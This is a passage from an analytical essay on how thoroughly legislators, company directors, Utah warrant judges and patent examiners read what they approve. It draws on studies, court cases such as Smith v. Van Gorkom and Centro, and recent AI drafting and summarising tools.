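- That person is loyal, in the sense of telling the legislator what the legislator would want to know.
- The legislator can tell when to ask.

On an ordinary bill in Congress, the first two conditions usually hold, because experienced lawyers write the text and committee staff know the subject.

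The loyalty of the people legislators rely on is less certain. Party whips tell members how to vote, and a Scottish journalist told Jones that this made reading a bill "barely worth it". A member who follows the whip can reasonably expect the vote to suit the party, but may learn nothing about what the bill does. Lobbyists may know a bill well but describe only the parts that help their clients. Legislators seem to distinguish between sources. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two states, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a committed member of the public did.

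Knowing when to ask is probably the hardest condition to meet. Someone who reads only a summary can ask about anything in it that looks odd, but can't notice what it leaves out. A US journalist told Jones that members generally have a good idea of what they are voting for, and that they look ignorant when the media report on small provisions they hadn't known about. In Zelizer's experiment, legislators could have asked about the bills they weren't briefed on, but the effect of the briefings suggests that they often didn't.

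Haste can also keep the first condition from being met. In 2017 Senator Jon Tester complained that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. At 250 words a page and 400 words a minute, reading it would take about five hours, not counting the time needed to look up the older laws it amended. Several aides could have divided up the pages, but none would have seen how the sections fitted together. The *New York Times* later reported that the law contained many errors and ambiguities. Such complaints are partly political, and Zelizer points out that Tester had earlier voted for the lengthy Affordable Care Act, but the bill would take just as long to read whatever the motive for complaining.

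In 2018, West Virginia legislators meant to give teachers a smaller pay rise but passed the full one because they voted on the wrong version of the bill. Even legislators who knew the policy well would have had to check the document itself to notice the mistake.

In 1971 Tom Moore, a member of the Texas House, in effect tested his colleagues by proposing a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". It passed unanimously. This is weak evidence about serious legislation, because honorary resolutions have few consequences and members had little reason to suspect a colleague of lying. But the loyalty condition did fail here, since the only person who knew what the resolution meant was deceiving the others.

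Cross and Gluck describe a longer-term change that makes delegation riskier. Congress increasingly departs from the traditional lawmaking process, and its statutes have become longer and contain more errors. They also come with fewer of the explanatory documents that members rely on instead of the text.

### Should legislators have to read the bill?

Hanah Volokh, a legal scholar, proposed a stricter rule in *A Read-the-Bill Rule for Congress* (2011), the article that Jones set out to rebut. Legislators who had not read a bill in full would have to vote no or not vote. Volokh argued that someone can understand the policy behind a bill without reading it, but must read the text to know what the law would be and what it would do. The rule would also discourage leaders from rushing a long bill to a vote, since members without time to read it could not vote for it.

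In 2009 John Conyers, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, made the best-known objection to reading every bill. He asked what good it did to read a thousand-page bill without two days and two lawyers to explain what it meant. Jones objects that reading every bill would take too much time. Conyers's objection is more basic, because it implies that members could take the time to read a bill and still not understand it. An MP Jones interviewed likewise found the text of many bills "increasingly impenetrable".

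Volokh also suggested giving members a version of the bill with the changes marked, which would answer part of Conyers's objection. It would not help a member who could follow the wording but not predict its effects. A requirement to understand bills would also be hard to enforce. One activist website published a model law that would have made legislators swear that they had read and understood each bill. A legislator could sincerely swear to that and be wrong, since people overestimate how well they understand the way things work.

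Still, some legislators do read every bill, and it can matter. *Some Legislators Do Read Every Bill before Voting*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post by Jerry Kopel's son, reports that Kopel did so throughout his 22 years in the Colorado House of Representatives and was sometimes the only member who had read the bill before voting.

In 1990 a bill to expand the state's power to seize property passed the Colorado House Judiciary Committee by 12 votes to 1. Kopel, who by then sat on a different committee, read it the weekend before the floor vote. He showed the House that it was much harsher than its lobbyists had claimed, and a large majority from both parties voted it down. The example was chosen by Kopel's son and flatters his father, and Colorado bills are easier to read because each is limited to a single subject. Even so, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that reading bills is pointless.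 The committee's approval had given legislators the usual assurance that someone had examined the bill, and Kopel discovered that this assurance was poor only by reading the bill himself.

Kopel's example supports having some independent readers more than it supports making everyone read. If each of a chamber's 100 members independently has a 5% chance of reading a given bill closely, the chance that at least one of them reads it is over 99%. If each has only a 1% chance, it falls to 63%. The average member of either chamber would score very badly on a test of its bills, but the first chamber would almost always have someone who could warn the rest. That reader would still have to be able to spot the problem and persuade the others. Haste does more damage than these figures suggest, because it makes all the members less likely to read the same bill.

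### AI drafts and AI summaries

Legislatures have begun to use AI in this work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and revise its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking much faster. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that US House staff would get access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Neither is evidence that legislators now understand less of what they vote on.

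An earlier case from Brazil illustrates why AI drafting alone may change little about how well legislators understand what they vote on. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, which the other councillors had not known. But if they approved colleagues' proposals without studying the wording, as many legislators do, they would have understood a human lawyer's draft no better.

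AI is most likely to undermine the condition that someone has read the text. Lawyers have to work through every clause when they draft a bill by hand, but they can pass on an AI system's draft after a quick look. Faster drafting could also give the same number of readers more and longer bills to read. If committee staff then used AI to write the summary, a bill could reach the floor with an author and a summary even though nobody had read it closely.

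AI summaries also affect whether legislators know when to ask questions. They could help considerably in poorly staffed legislatures, where most members have nobody to prepare a short report on every bill. Zelizer's experiment suggests that such reports change what legislators do. A member could also ask an AI system how a bill would affect a particular farm or hospital. But a fluent summary that omits an important exception gives the member no reason to look further. Even an imperfect summary is probably an improvement for a member who would otherwise vote without any information. The larger danger is that committee staff come to rely on imperfect summaries, because hundreds of members already depend on those staff having read the bill.

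## What company directors read before they approve

Company directors, unlike members of Congress, who have no legal duty to read the bills they pass, have a legal duty to inform themselves. Courts have occasionally held directors liable for approving documents they had not read or understood. Much of what directors know about a decision comes from the board pack, the bundle of reports and proposals that company staff send them before each meeting.

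### Reading the board pack

The average board pack at companies with a turnover above £500 million is 294 pages long, up from 267 in 2023, according to Pantelides in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*. Packs were already growing before AI. Directors spend three to four hours on each pack and can read up to 30 pages an hour, so they can read 90 to 120 pages, or at most about two fifths of the pack. Reading all of it at that speed would take nearly ten hours.

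Pantelides wrote the article for Board Intelligence, a firm that sells board-reporting services and so benefits if companies think their packs are too long. The firm takes its reading speed from its own advisory work. In another survey, which it ran with Cambridge Judge Business School, directors spent just under four hours on a pack. But van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* gives the sample as only 50 people, 72% of them company secretaries and 10% non-executive directors. Company secretaries organise the board's papers, so most of these answers were probably estimates of how long other people spent reading.

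The two-fifths figure also depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. If a page holds 250 words, 30 pages an hour is 125 words a minute, half the ordinary pace for an adult. At 400 words a minute, which few people exceed, a director could read all 294 pages in just over three hours. So a director who spends four hours on a pack may have read every word, but probably won't have had time to work through the tables as well, compare them with last month's and think about what is missing.

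Independent figures are scarce, but they also suggest that directors are short of time. In McKinsey's April 2013 survey of 772 directors, reported in *Improving board governance*, those at European companies spent an average of 29 days a year on all their board work. Pantelides estimates that directors of the largest companies receive nearly 600 pages a month, including committee packs. At 30 pages an hour, reading all of that would take about 30 eight-hour days a year, slightly more than the European directors spent on all their board work, including meetings. The comparison is rough, because McKinsey's respondents came from companies of every size and the two sets of figures are more than ten years apart.

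Some packs are far longer. The directors' lawyers in the Centro case, who had an obvious reason to pick a long pack, told the Federal Court of Australia that one in May 2007 had more than 1,180 pages. Reading it would take 39 hours at the same speed.

Besides the length of their packs, directors complain about timing and candour. In Board Intelligence's research, 55% said they got their packs less than five working days before the meeting, and 42% thought management was not upfront enough about bad news. Directors also get less from their reading when they don't know the subject. For two decades, the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted people who ran its branches, and Pantelides says this happened partly because the board could not challenge what it heard about the Horizon IT system. Alice Perkins, a former chair, told the public inquiry, "I wasn't familiar with the IT language."

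### What directors say they understand

McKinsey had also surveyed 1,597 directors in 2011 for *Governance since the economic crisis*. In both years, directors rated how well their boards understood five subjects.

| Subject | Complete understanding, 2011 | Complete understanding, 2013 | Limited or no understanding, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial position | 36% | 44% | 9% |
| Current strategy | 21% | 34% | 13% |
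| How the company creates value | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Industry dynamics | 10% | 16% | 23% |
| Risks the company faces | 14% | 15% | 29% |

Most of the others chose "good understanding". In 2011, 44% of directors said their boards simply reviewed and approved the strategies management proposed. Only 6% of directors of financial companies claimed a complete understanding of their industry's dynamics, less than three years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

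The high ratings deserve little weight, because they are self-reports and a director may rate the whole board highly when one colleague is an expert. The rise from 21% to 34% for strategy could mean that boards had learned more, or it could reflect who answered. Chairs made up a third of the 2013 sample, and in 2011 they had viewed their boards more favorably than other directors did.

The low ratings are more credible than the high ones. Twenty-nine percent of directors told a consultant that their board had limited or no understanding of the company's risks, and they had little to gain by saying so. But some of them may have been thinking of their colleagues, since this is easier to say about a board than about oneself.

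### What boards do with proposals

Minutes of board meetings show what directors did without relying on their memory or their opinion of themselves. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained uncensored minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes covered a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach coded 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings by hand and identified 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates.

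Boards asked for more information on 8% of these items. They took some initiative of their own on 8.1%, which includes small changes such as revising a few details of a lease. Management offered a choice between at least two options on only 1% of items. When it came to a vote, boards departed partly or wholly from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3%, which its text uses for votes that were not unanimous.)

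Boards look less passive over a whole meeting, because a meeting covered about six items on average. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

Directors may raise few objections because they are rubber-stamping proposals or because the proposals are good. A chief executive may also drop a proposal before the meeting if the board seems likely to refuse it, and directors may settle their doubts by telephone. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that the minutes miss such conversations. Requests for more information are also ambiguous, because a director may have read the papers closely and found a gap, or may not have read them and be asking for something they already contain. The lack of alternatives is a clearer problem for comprehension, because directors who see only one option have to work out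 for themselves what else the company could do.

The companies were also unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who typically received between $185 and $350 per meeting regardless of the company's results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still think other boards probably deal with their chief executives in much the same way. The boards they studied resembled those of listed companies in size and composition, and behaved much like the boards that directors describe in interview studies.

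### Informed approval in Delaware

Directors give *informed approval* when they have first gathered the important information they could reasonably get. The best-known American case on what this requires is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1985), and Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reproduces the opinion.

Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, which made most of its money by leasing railway cars. In September 1980 he privately suggested to a buyer, Jay Pritzker, a price of $55 a share, or about $690 million for the whole company, when the shares were trading at about $38. He had based the $55 on whether a buyer could use Trans Union's cash flow to repay the money borrowed for the purchase, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

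Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors why. The presentation lasted 20 minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study it, and they had no written summary and no valuation. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, but no director asked why or asked to see the study behind this. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

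In October, when senior managers rebelled against the sale, the board also approved amendments that nobody had yet written down. Van Gorkom understood that they would leave Trans Union free to look for better offers. The text that Pritzker delivered two days later, which Van Gorkom signed without checking, did allow this, but it also made a better offer much harder to accept.

Delaware courts do not normally second-guess business decisions. Under the *business judgment rule*, they presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The court held, by three votes to two, that the rule did not protect Trans Union's directors because they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them".

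The court required credible evidence from the time of the decision that the directors knew what they were doing, though they did not have to read every contract word for word. They could also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but a report had to be relevant to the decision and they could not rely on it blindly. Van Gorkom's presentation did not count because he had not read the agreement either. Directors can rely on someone else's understanding of a text only if that person has read it, and at the meeting only an outside lawyer had a copy in front of him.

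One of the dissenting judges objected that these directors were highly qualified and knew the company well. Within the previous two months they had reviewed a consultants' study and a five-year forecast. The five directors who worked for Trans Union had a combined 116 years at the company. The objection is reasonable when applied to the price, which experienced directors might be able to judge without many documents. But they could not have known the agreement's terms on rival offers from experience.

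According to Open Casebook, this is the one case in which Delaware courts have made directors with no personal interest in a deal pay damages for a lack of care. Premiums for directors' liability insurance rose sharply. Delaware's legislature then let companies remove this liability in their charters, and such provisions are now standard. According to the casebook, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. The duty to be informed still exists, but directors who neglect it have little reason to fear having to pay damages, so the rule is weak evidence that boards inform themselves.

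### Reading the accounts in Australia

The Centro judgment requires more of directors than *Van Gorkom* does, at least for annual accounts. Australian law requires directors to declare that in their opinion the accounts give a true and fair view, and the Federal Court of Australia held that directors must form that opinion themselves. Each director must read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he or she knows about the company.

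To do this, directors must know the difference between current and non-current liabilities, and must know that a company has to disclose certain important events that happen after its financial year ends. They do not have to master the accounting standards or check every figure.

Directors may also rely on specialist advice, unless they know or ought to know something that makes the reliance unreasonable. The judge accepted that Centro's directors had good grounds to trust their finance staff and auditors. They still lost, because the law requires directors to approve the accounts themselves, and they cannot meet that duty just by trusting others.

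In 2010, a New Zealand court had been more forgiving of the directors of the carpet maker Feltex, whose accounts had also failed to list a bank debt as current. The judge found the new accounting standards so complex that the directors were entitled to rely on experts, and thought it quite unrealistic to expect them to do the work themselves. The Australian judge replied that Centro's directors didn't have to apply complex standards, only to notice that the accounts contradicted what they already knew about the group's debts.

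An auditor with more than 40 years' experience, called as a witness by Centro's non-executive directors, said it would be "rare indeed" for a non-executive director to spot a failure to comply with accounting policies. The judge accepted that it might be rare, but held that this did not remove the duty. The auditor was testifying for the defence and gave no count. The testimony is still useful evidence of how often directors normally notice such failures, because the auditor had watched many boards at work, not only ones that ended up in court.

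The same witness pointed out that Centro's monthly funding reports gave the average maturity of the group's debts as between 3 and 4.7 years, which would suggest that no large repayment was close. But an average can be that long even when a large repayment is due soon. If half of a company's debt falls due in six months and the other half in seven and a half years, the average is four years.

The judge did not accept the volume of paper as an excuse, since a board can control how much information it receives. He cited an earlier Australian judge, who said in 1991 that an ordinary adult with a general knowledge of one failed organisation could have seen the important facts in its accounts by considering them and the auditor's report for half an hour. If so, directors with four hours for a pack have time to look for the most important problems in the main accounts if they start there, though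 they may still leave three fifths of the pack unread.

### AI summaries of board papers

Directors have begun to use AI to cut down their reading. In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. More than half of the directors said their companies had no policy on such use. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, lists summarising board papers among the most common uses.

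Other sources disagree about how common the practice is. NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* reports that three quarters of 777 Norwegian board members said they used AI in their board work. But these members chose to take part, and 57% of them used AI every day, according to NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*. Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* reports that few boards appear to use AI for their own work. It cites focus groups with more than 50 directors, most of whom rarely or never did so.

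Part of the disagreement may come from whom researchers ask. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) surveyed members of a society for corporate governance professionals, most of whom did not know whether their directors used AI tools. Directors who paste board papers into a chatbot at home may not tell the company.

These surveys measured use, not comprehension. The Irish Examiner's *AI skills vary among Irish business chiefs* reports that 76% of respondents thought AI summaries should only supplement their own review of board papers. Some who said so may still read only the summary when a long pack arrives two days before the meeting.

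AI summaries could help directors who would otherwise choose the wrong 120 pages to read. If Trans Union's directors had asked for a copy of the merger agreement, an AI system could have summarised it during the meeting. Several later said they had approved the sale on the understanding that the company could accept a better offer. A summary might have shown them that the agreement did not clearly allow this.

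At Centro, a summary of the accounts would probably have repeated the error, because the accounts put the debts in the wrong category. The directors needed to compare the accounts with earlier board papers about loans and guarantees. An AI system with access to those papers might have found the contradiction, but only if someone had asked it to look. Under the Australian judgment, a director who read only the summary before approving the accounts would almost certainly breach the duty of care, even if the summary was accurate.

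## How judges review search warrants

In Utah, a computer system records how long judges take to review search warrant applications. Its records cover nearly every application in the state for almost three years, so researchers know far more about these judges' review times than about those of legislators or of company directors like Centro's.

The US Constitution requires police to get a warrant for many searches, including most searches of homes. An officer applies by swearing a written statement, called an *affidavit*. The judge must decide whether the affidavit establishes *probable cause*, which means roughly that the facts would lead a sensible person to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched. The warrant must also specify what the police may search and seize. Suspects almost never know about the application, so nobody argues against it. *Do Judges Actually Read Search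 Warrants?* (2026), a Proof Over Precedent podcast interview with the researchers who studied the Utah records, gives examples of errors a judge should catch. For instance, an address might not exist, or an affidavit might say the suspect lives in one house and ask to search another.

### What Utah's system records

Before Utah introduced electronic warrants in 2008, officers had to travel to a judge for a signature, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). An officer now fills in a template on a computer, and the system alerts the judge on call. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley explain in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025) that review time runs from when the judge opens the application to when the judge decides. A judge who refuses has to give a reason, while one who approves submits a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in.

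On 28 March 2017, the system began recording when a judge opened each application. Researchers needed this record to separate the time the judge spent on the review from the time the application spent waiting in a queue.

The recorded review time measures how long the application was open, not how long the judge spent reading it. One application stayed open for 126 days.

### How long the reviews took

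De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed 33,465 applications that 119 judges received between March 2017 and January 2020. The times below are in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
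| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges decided 11% of the applications (3,684) in a minute or less. They took more than twice as long to refuse an application as to approve one. In principle, refusing should be quicker, because one missing requirement is enough to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve applications and slow down when something looks wrong. That is plausible, although some of the extra time must go into writing the reason for refusal.

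The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which a fast reader, at 400 words a minute, would need 2 minutes 27 seconds to read. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, leaving such a reader 23 seconds to think and issue the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or did not read in full, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

A judge may have good reason to skim, because much of an affidavit has little bearing on probable cause. Each one includes standard wording and what Utah's officers call a "hero statement", an account of the officer's training and experience. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of the case, the median length fell to 465 words. An adult reading at an ordinary 238 words a minute would finish those in just under two minutes. The median approval is therefore long enough for a judge who goes straight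 to the facts, with most of another minute left to decide. The fastest tenth of approvals is harder to defend, because reading 465 words in 57 seconds means reading about 490 words a minute.

### Whether longer applications take longer

If judges read applications, they should spend more time on long ones. The correlation between the length of an approved affidavit and the time a judge spent on it was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the UConn Today article *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said this suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

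The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. A few very long review times can distort an ordinary correlation, and such times probably reflect interruptions more than reading. The researchers removed the 17 longest reviews from most of their analysis, but one of the remaining approvals took 43 hours. After they controlled for the type of warrant, the judge, the district and the date, they found that every 600 extra words added about a minute to the review, which is roughly the speed at which people can scan a text for particular words.

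Medians are much less sensitive to interruptions. The study gives median review times for approved warrants that concerned a single type of crime, and these times rise with the length of the warrant. The last column divides the median length by the median time.

| Type of crime | Warrants timed | Median words | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
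| Drugs | 31 | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 2,754 | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

These figures count against the idea that judges paid no attention to length. De Figueiredo and colleagues see little significance in them, because the times for most categories are within a minute of each other although the lengths differ by hundreds of words. But property and vice affidavits differ by 267 words, which a fast reader can read in about 40 seconds, and judges spent 27 seconds longer on the longer ones. This fits judges reading quickly and spending more time when there was more to read. The pattern could also arise if judges thought harder about some crimes than others, and the table omits most approved warrants because they did not fit a single category.

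### Innocent explanations for the short times

Judges and lawyers who saw early results suggested several reasons why the times might be misleadingly short, and the researchers tested them.

Applications to test a driver's blood for alcohol are formulaic, and they are urgent because the body is breaking down the alcohol. Judges approved these in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. Leaving them out raised the median approval time from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Judges may also need little time for an application they have already sent back once, but counting only first submissions raised the median for all reviews by just two seconds.

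The correlation between review time and the number of words describing the facts was 0.066, almost the same as for the whole affidavit, so standard wording did not explain the weak link between review time and length either. Long interruptions distort the 0.066 figure too.

The remaining explanation is that officers often submit nearly identical affidavits, for example when they want to search the homes of several suspects in one case. A judge who has read the first can properly approve the rest much faster. Nearly half of the approved affidavits shared at least 90% of their wording with another one. To the researchers' surprise, the median approval time fell to 2:38 when they removed all of these.

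This check is not quite conclusive because it removed every affidavit in a matching set, including the first, which the judge would have had to read from the beginning. A better check would keep the first one a judge saw and remove only the later copies.

### The judiciary's average of 12 minutes

The Utah Judiciary rejects the study's findings. In an April 2026 statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary says it raised concerns about the methods and pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It also says its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. KSL wrote that the study found an average of three minutes, which makes it sound as if one side must be badly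 wrong.

The study's three-minute figure is a median. Suppose a judge reviews ten applications in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 90 minutes, the last because a phone call interrupted her. The median is 3 minutes, but the interrupted review raises the mean to 12.

The Utah records are skewed in the same way. The mean review time is 22 minutes 45 seconds, but it falls to 9 minutes 3 seconds without the 17 reviews (about one application in 2,000) that lasted more than 60 hours. The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes lies between the study's two means, so the judiciary and the study could be describing much the same records.

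In an earlier batch of state data, the mean was also far above the typical time. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that judges took an average of about eight minutes per warrant across nearly 9,400 approvals, but approved almost 60% of them in less than three minutes.

The mean review time helps a court plan how many judges it needs on call, if judges are actually working during the long reviews. The median is a better measure of how much attention a typical application gets. The share of applications that judges approve within a minute is a better measure of the risk of careless approval, because the mean can be 12 minutes even when judges approve thousands of applications in less than one.

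The accuracy of the data is still in dispute. The statement that KSL quotes does not specify the inaccuracies, the years the 12 minutes covers, or how the judiciary treated very long reviews. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss one complaint from judges, that the software sometimes logged them out mid-review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, some long reviews would look short. The researchers found no sign of this, but say the data they received would probably not have revealed it. The judiciary could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the median review time from its own records and the share of reviews that took less than a minute.

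### Reviews in 1980

Judges were reviewing warrants quickly before the electronic system existed. For *The Search Warrant Process*, Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter studied warrants in seven American cities, using records from 1980. In a city they call River City, they watched officers present 84 applications to magistrates. The median proceeding took 2 minutes 12 seconds, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues, who cite the full 1985 report. About 65% took two and a half minutes or less.

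Judges were deciding warrant applications in two or three minutes decades before software could have been the reason. AI doesn't explain the Utah times either, because those records end in January 2020. The longer time in Utah, 3:03 compared with 2:12 in the older proceedings, is not good evidence that judges have become more careful. The older figure comes from 84 proceedings in one city, where the magistrates had an observer in the room and could question the officer in person. The judge in Utah usually sees only a document, and the Utah time includes issuing the warrant and any interruptions.

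### What the approved warrants contained

Short review times would matter less if the approved warrants were justified. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and their supporting affidavits. They expected most to be justified, and found several with little or no basis.

In one case, officers stopped a car and found a stolen gun under the passenger seat. They asked for DNA samples from both people in the car, but the affidavit did not explain what the DNA would help prove. In another, an officer had good evidence that someone was sharing child pornography over a particular internet connection, and the judge allowed a search of everyone living at the address. That affidavit dates from 2013, more than three years before the system began recording when judges opened applications, so the judge may have taken a long time to approve the search.

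The researchers then looked at approvals that took a minute or less. Excluding drink-driving cases and repeat applications, there were 1,863, and the researchers read 40 of them. The affidavits in this fast group were about as long as the rest. One gave nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts to justify letting police search at night without knocking, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds. Nobody can read that fast, but about half of the 1,863 affidavits were near-copies of another, so the judge may have read a similar one shortly before.

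Another application took 39 seconds to review. The officer, or the software, had put "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the place to be searched. The judge approved the warrant with the same wording, and the warrant did not identify the phone's owner. Read literally, it let the police seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake probably did no harm, but anyone who read the finished warrant should have noticed it, since the affidavit's facts took up only four sentences.

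These examples show that judges approve some applications they should refuse or send back. The study does not show how often this happens, because it does not report how many of the 231 applications were deficient. The researchers also could not read the applications that judges had refused, so they could not calculate what share of deficient applications judges caught.

Careful reading does not reveal every flaw in an affidavit. In 2020, Louisville police shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home while carrying out a search warrant that allowed them to enter without knocking. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. A judge could have noticed that the affidavit gave little or no reason to think Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or would destroy evidence. But investigators later found that it also contained false statements, which a judge may have had no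 way to detect.

### Rubber-stamping and quick, competent review

A judge rubber-stamps an application if she would have approved it regardless of its contents, so the length of her review is not enough to establish whether she did.

The time a judge takes to approve a warrant application does not by itself show whether she rubber-stamped it. Suppose an officer wants a blood sample from a driver who smelled of alcohol and failed a roadside test. An experienced judge may find those facts in twenty seconds and approve the application correctly. If she would have refused the same form with the facts left blank, she has not rubber-stamped it. Another judge might open the form, eat dinner and approve it half an hour later without reading it. He has rubber-stamped it, even though the timestamps are consistent with a careful review.

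Few judges would approve an application regardless of what it said. A judge may refuse every application that gives no facts, yet approve one whose facts have nothing to do with the items the police want to seize. It is therefore more precise to ask, for one kind of flaw at a time, whether it would have changed the decision. The judge who approved the iPhone warrant might well have refused a blank form, but the fact that the owner's name was missing did not change the decision.

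De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges in Utah are not purely rubber-stamping applications, because they refuse some and differ widely from each other. About twenty judges had a median review time of two minutes or less, and for a few it was around a minute. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in December 2025, finds its concerns persuasive but notes that nobody knows how long a review should take.

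The refusals are good evidence that many judges react to some of what they read, but they don't show which flaws the judges notice. A judge who approves every application may still be rubber-stamping, even if other judges read carefully.

Some of the speed may come from skill. Judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers were on average more than two minutes faster than other judges, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Defence lawyers are practised at finding the weak points of a warrant, so they may know where to look. But the researchers also suggest that a conservative state appoints only those defence lawyers who are unusually sympathetic to the police. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

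### Why approval rates settle little

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. These high rates may reflect lenient review, but they also depend on the quality of the applications. Officers learn what judges accept and choose which applications to submit, and in some districts a prosecutor often checks the application first.

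Suppose that 970 of every 1,000 applications deserve approval. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, only three percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A reviewer who catches only half of the 30 bad applications and wrongly refuses 15 good ones would also approve 97%, but 15 unjustified searches would go ahead.

Nobody knows what share of warrant applications deserves approval. If it is 98%, Utah's judges might be making no mistakes. If it is 80%, they would be approving nine out of ten bad applications even if they never refused a good one.

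The 98% figure is also less informative than the 93%. Most applications that fail at first succeed later. The officer may have filled a gap that the judge found, which is how review should work, or may have found a more lenient judge. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a judge they preferred came on duty.

Leaving out withdrawn applications may also understate how much judges scrutinize applications. Half of the withdrawn applications had been open for more than six and a half minutes when the officer withdrew them, so some officers may have withdrawn theirs because the judge had raised a doubt. With withdrawn applications included, judges approved 90% of applications on first submission and 97% eventually.

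In 2019 the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, proposed requiring judges to show that they had read warrant applications. The courts replied that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. But such evidence would rarely be discovered. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A search that finds nothing may never lead to a trial where someone could challenge the warrant. And people whose records the police get from a phone company may never learn of the search.

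### Evidence that would settle it

To find out how well judges review warrants, researchers would need the applications that judges refused as well as those they approved. Utah does not keep them for long. One agency told de Figueiredo and colleagues that its system deletes applications after 21 days, but its training material gives the period as six months.

If the state kept warrant applications, several independent lawyers could read a random sample without knowing what the judge had decided. Researchers could then calculate what share of the good applications and what share of the bad ones the judges had approved. The lawyers would not always agree. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave answers ranging from 10% to 90% when asked how certain one must be to have probable cause. So it would be best to count only the applications on which nearly all the lawyers agreed.

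Comparing fast and slow reviews in such a sample would help show whether speed makes reviews worse, but judges probably spend less time on easy applications. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing judges' decisions on a sound application with their decisions on a copy that lacks a crucial fact. With the courts' consent, they could place one version, chosen at random, among each judge's real applications, and no search would follow.

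A cheaper method would use the lists of seized items that police file after a search. If searches that judges approved within a minute found the evidence police were looking for as often as other searches did, quick approvals would be less worrying. This would be only an indirect test of the judges' review, because a search can find drugs even if the affidavit gave no good reason to expect any. De Figueiredo and colleagues plan to study what searches found. Judges rarely hear whether a search they approved found anything, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

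The researchers also suggest random audits, in which a second judge reviews the same applications. They doubt that requiring a minimum time before approval would help. Officers would wait longer, but a judge could leave the application open without reading it, and the timestamps would no longer show which reviews had been too short.

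## How regulators check what they sign off

Judges in Utah chose how long to spend on each warrant application, so researchers could not tell from their records whether hurrying made the reviews worse. The US patent office sets how long its examiners have for each application, and cuts that time whenever it promotes them. Two legal scholars used these cuts to measure how reviewers' decisions change when they have less time.

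### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, among other requirements. She searches for *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications, and compares the invention with it. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so she must grant the patent unless she can give a reason to refuse it, even if she ran out of time to find one.

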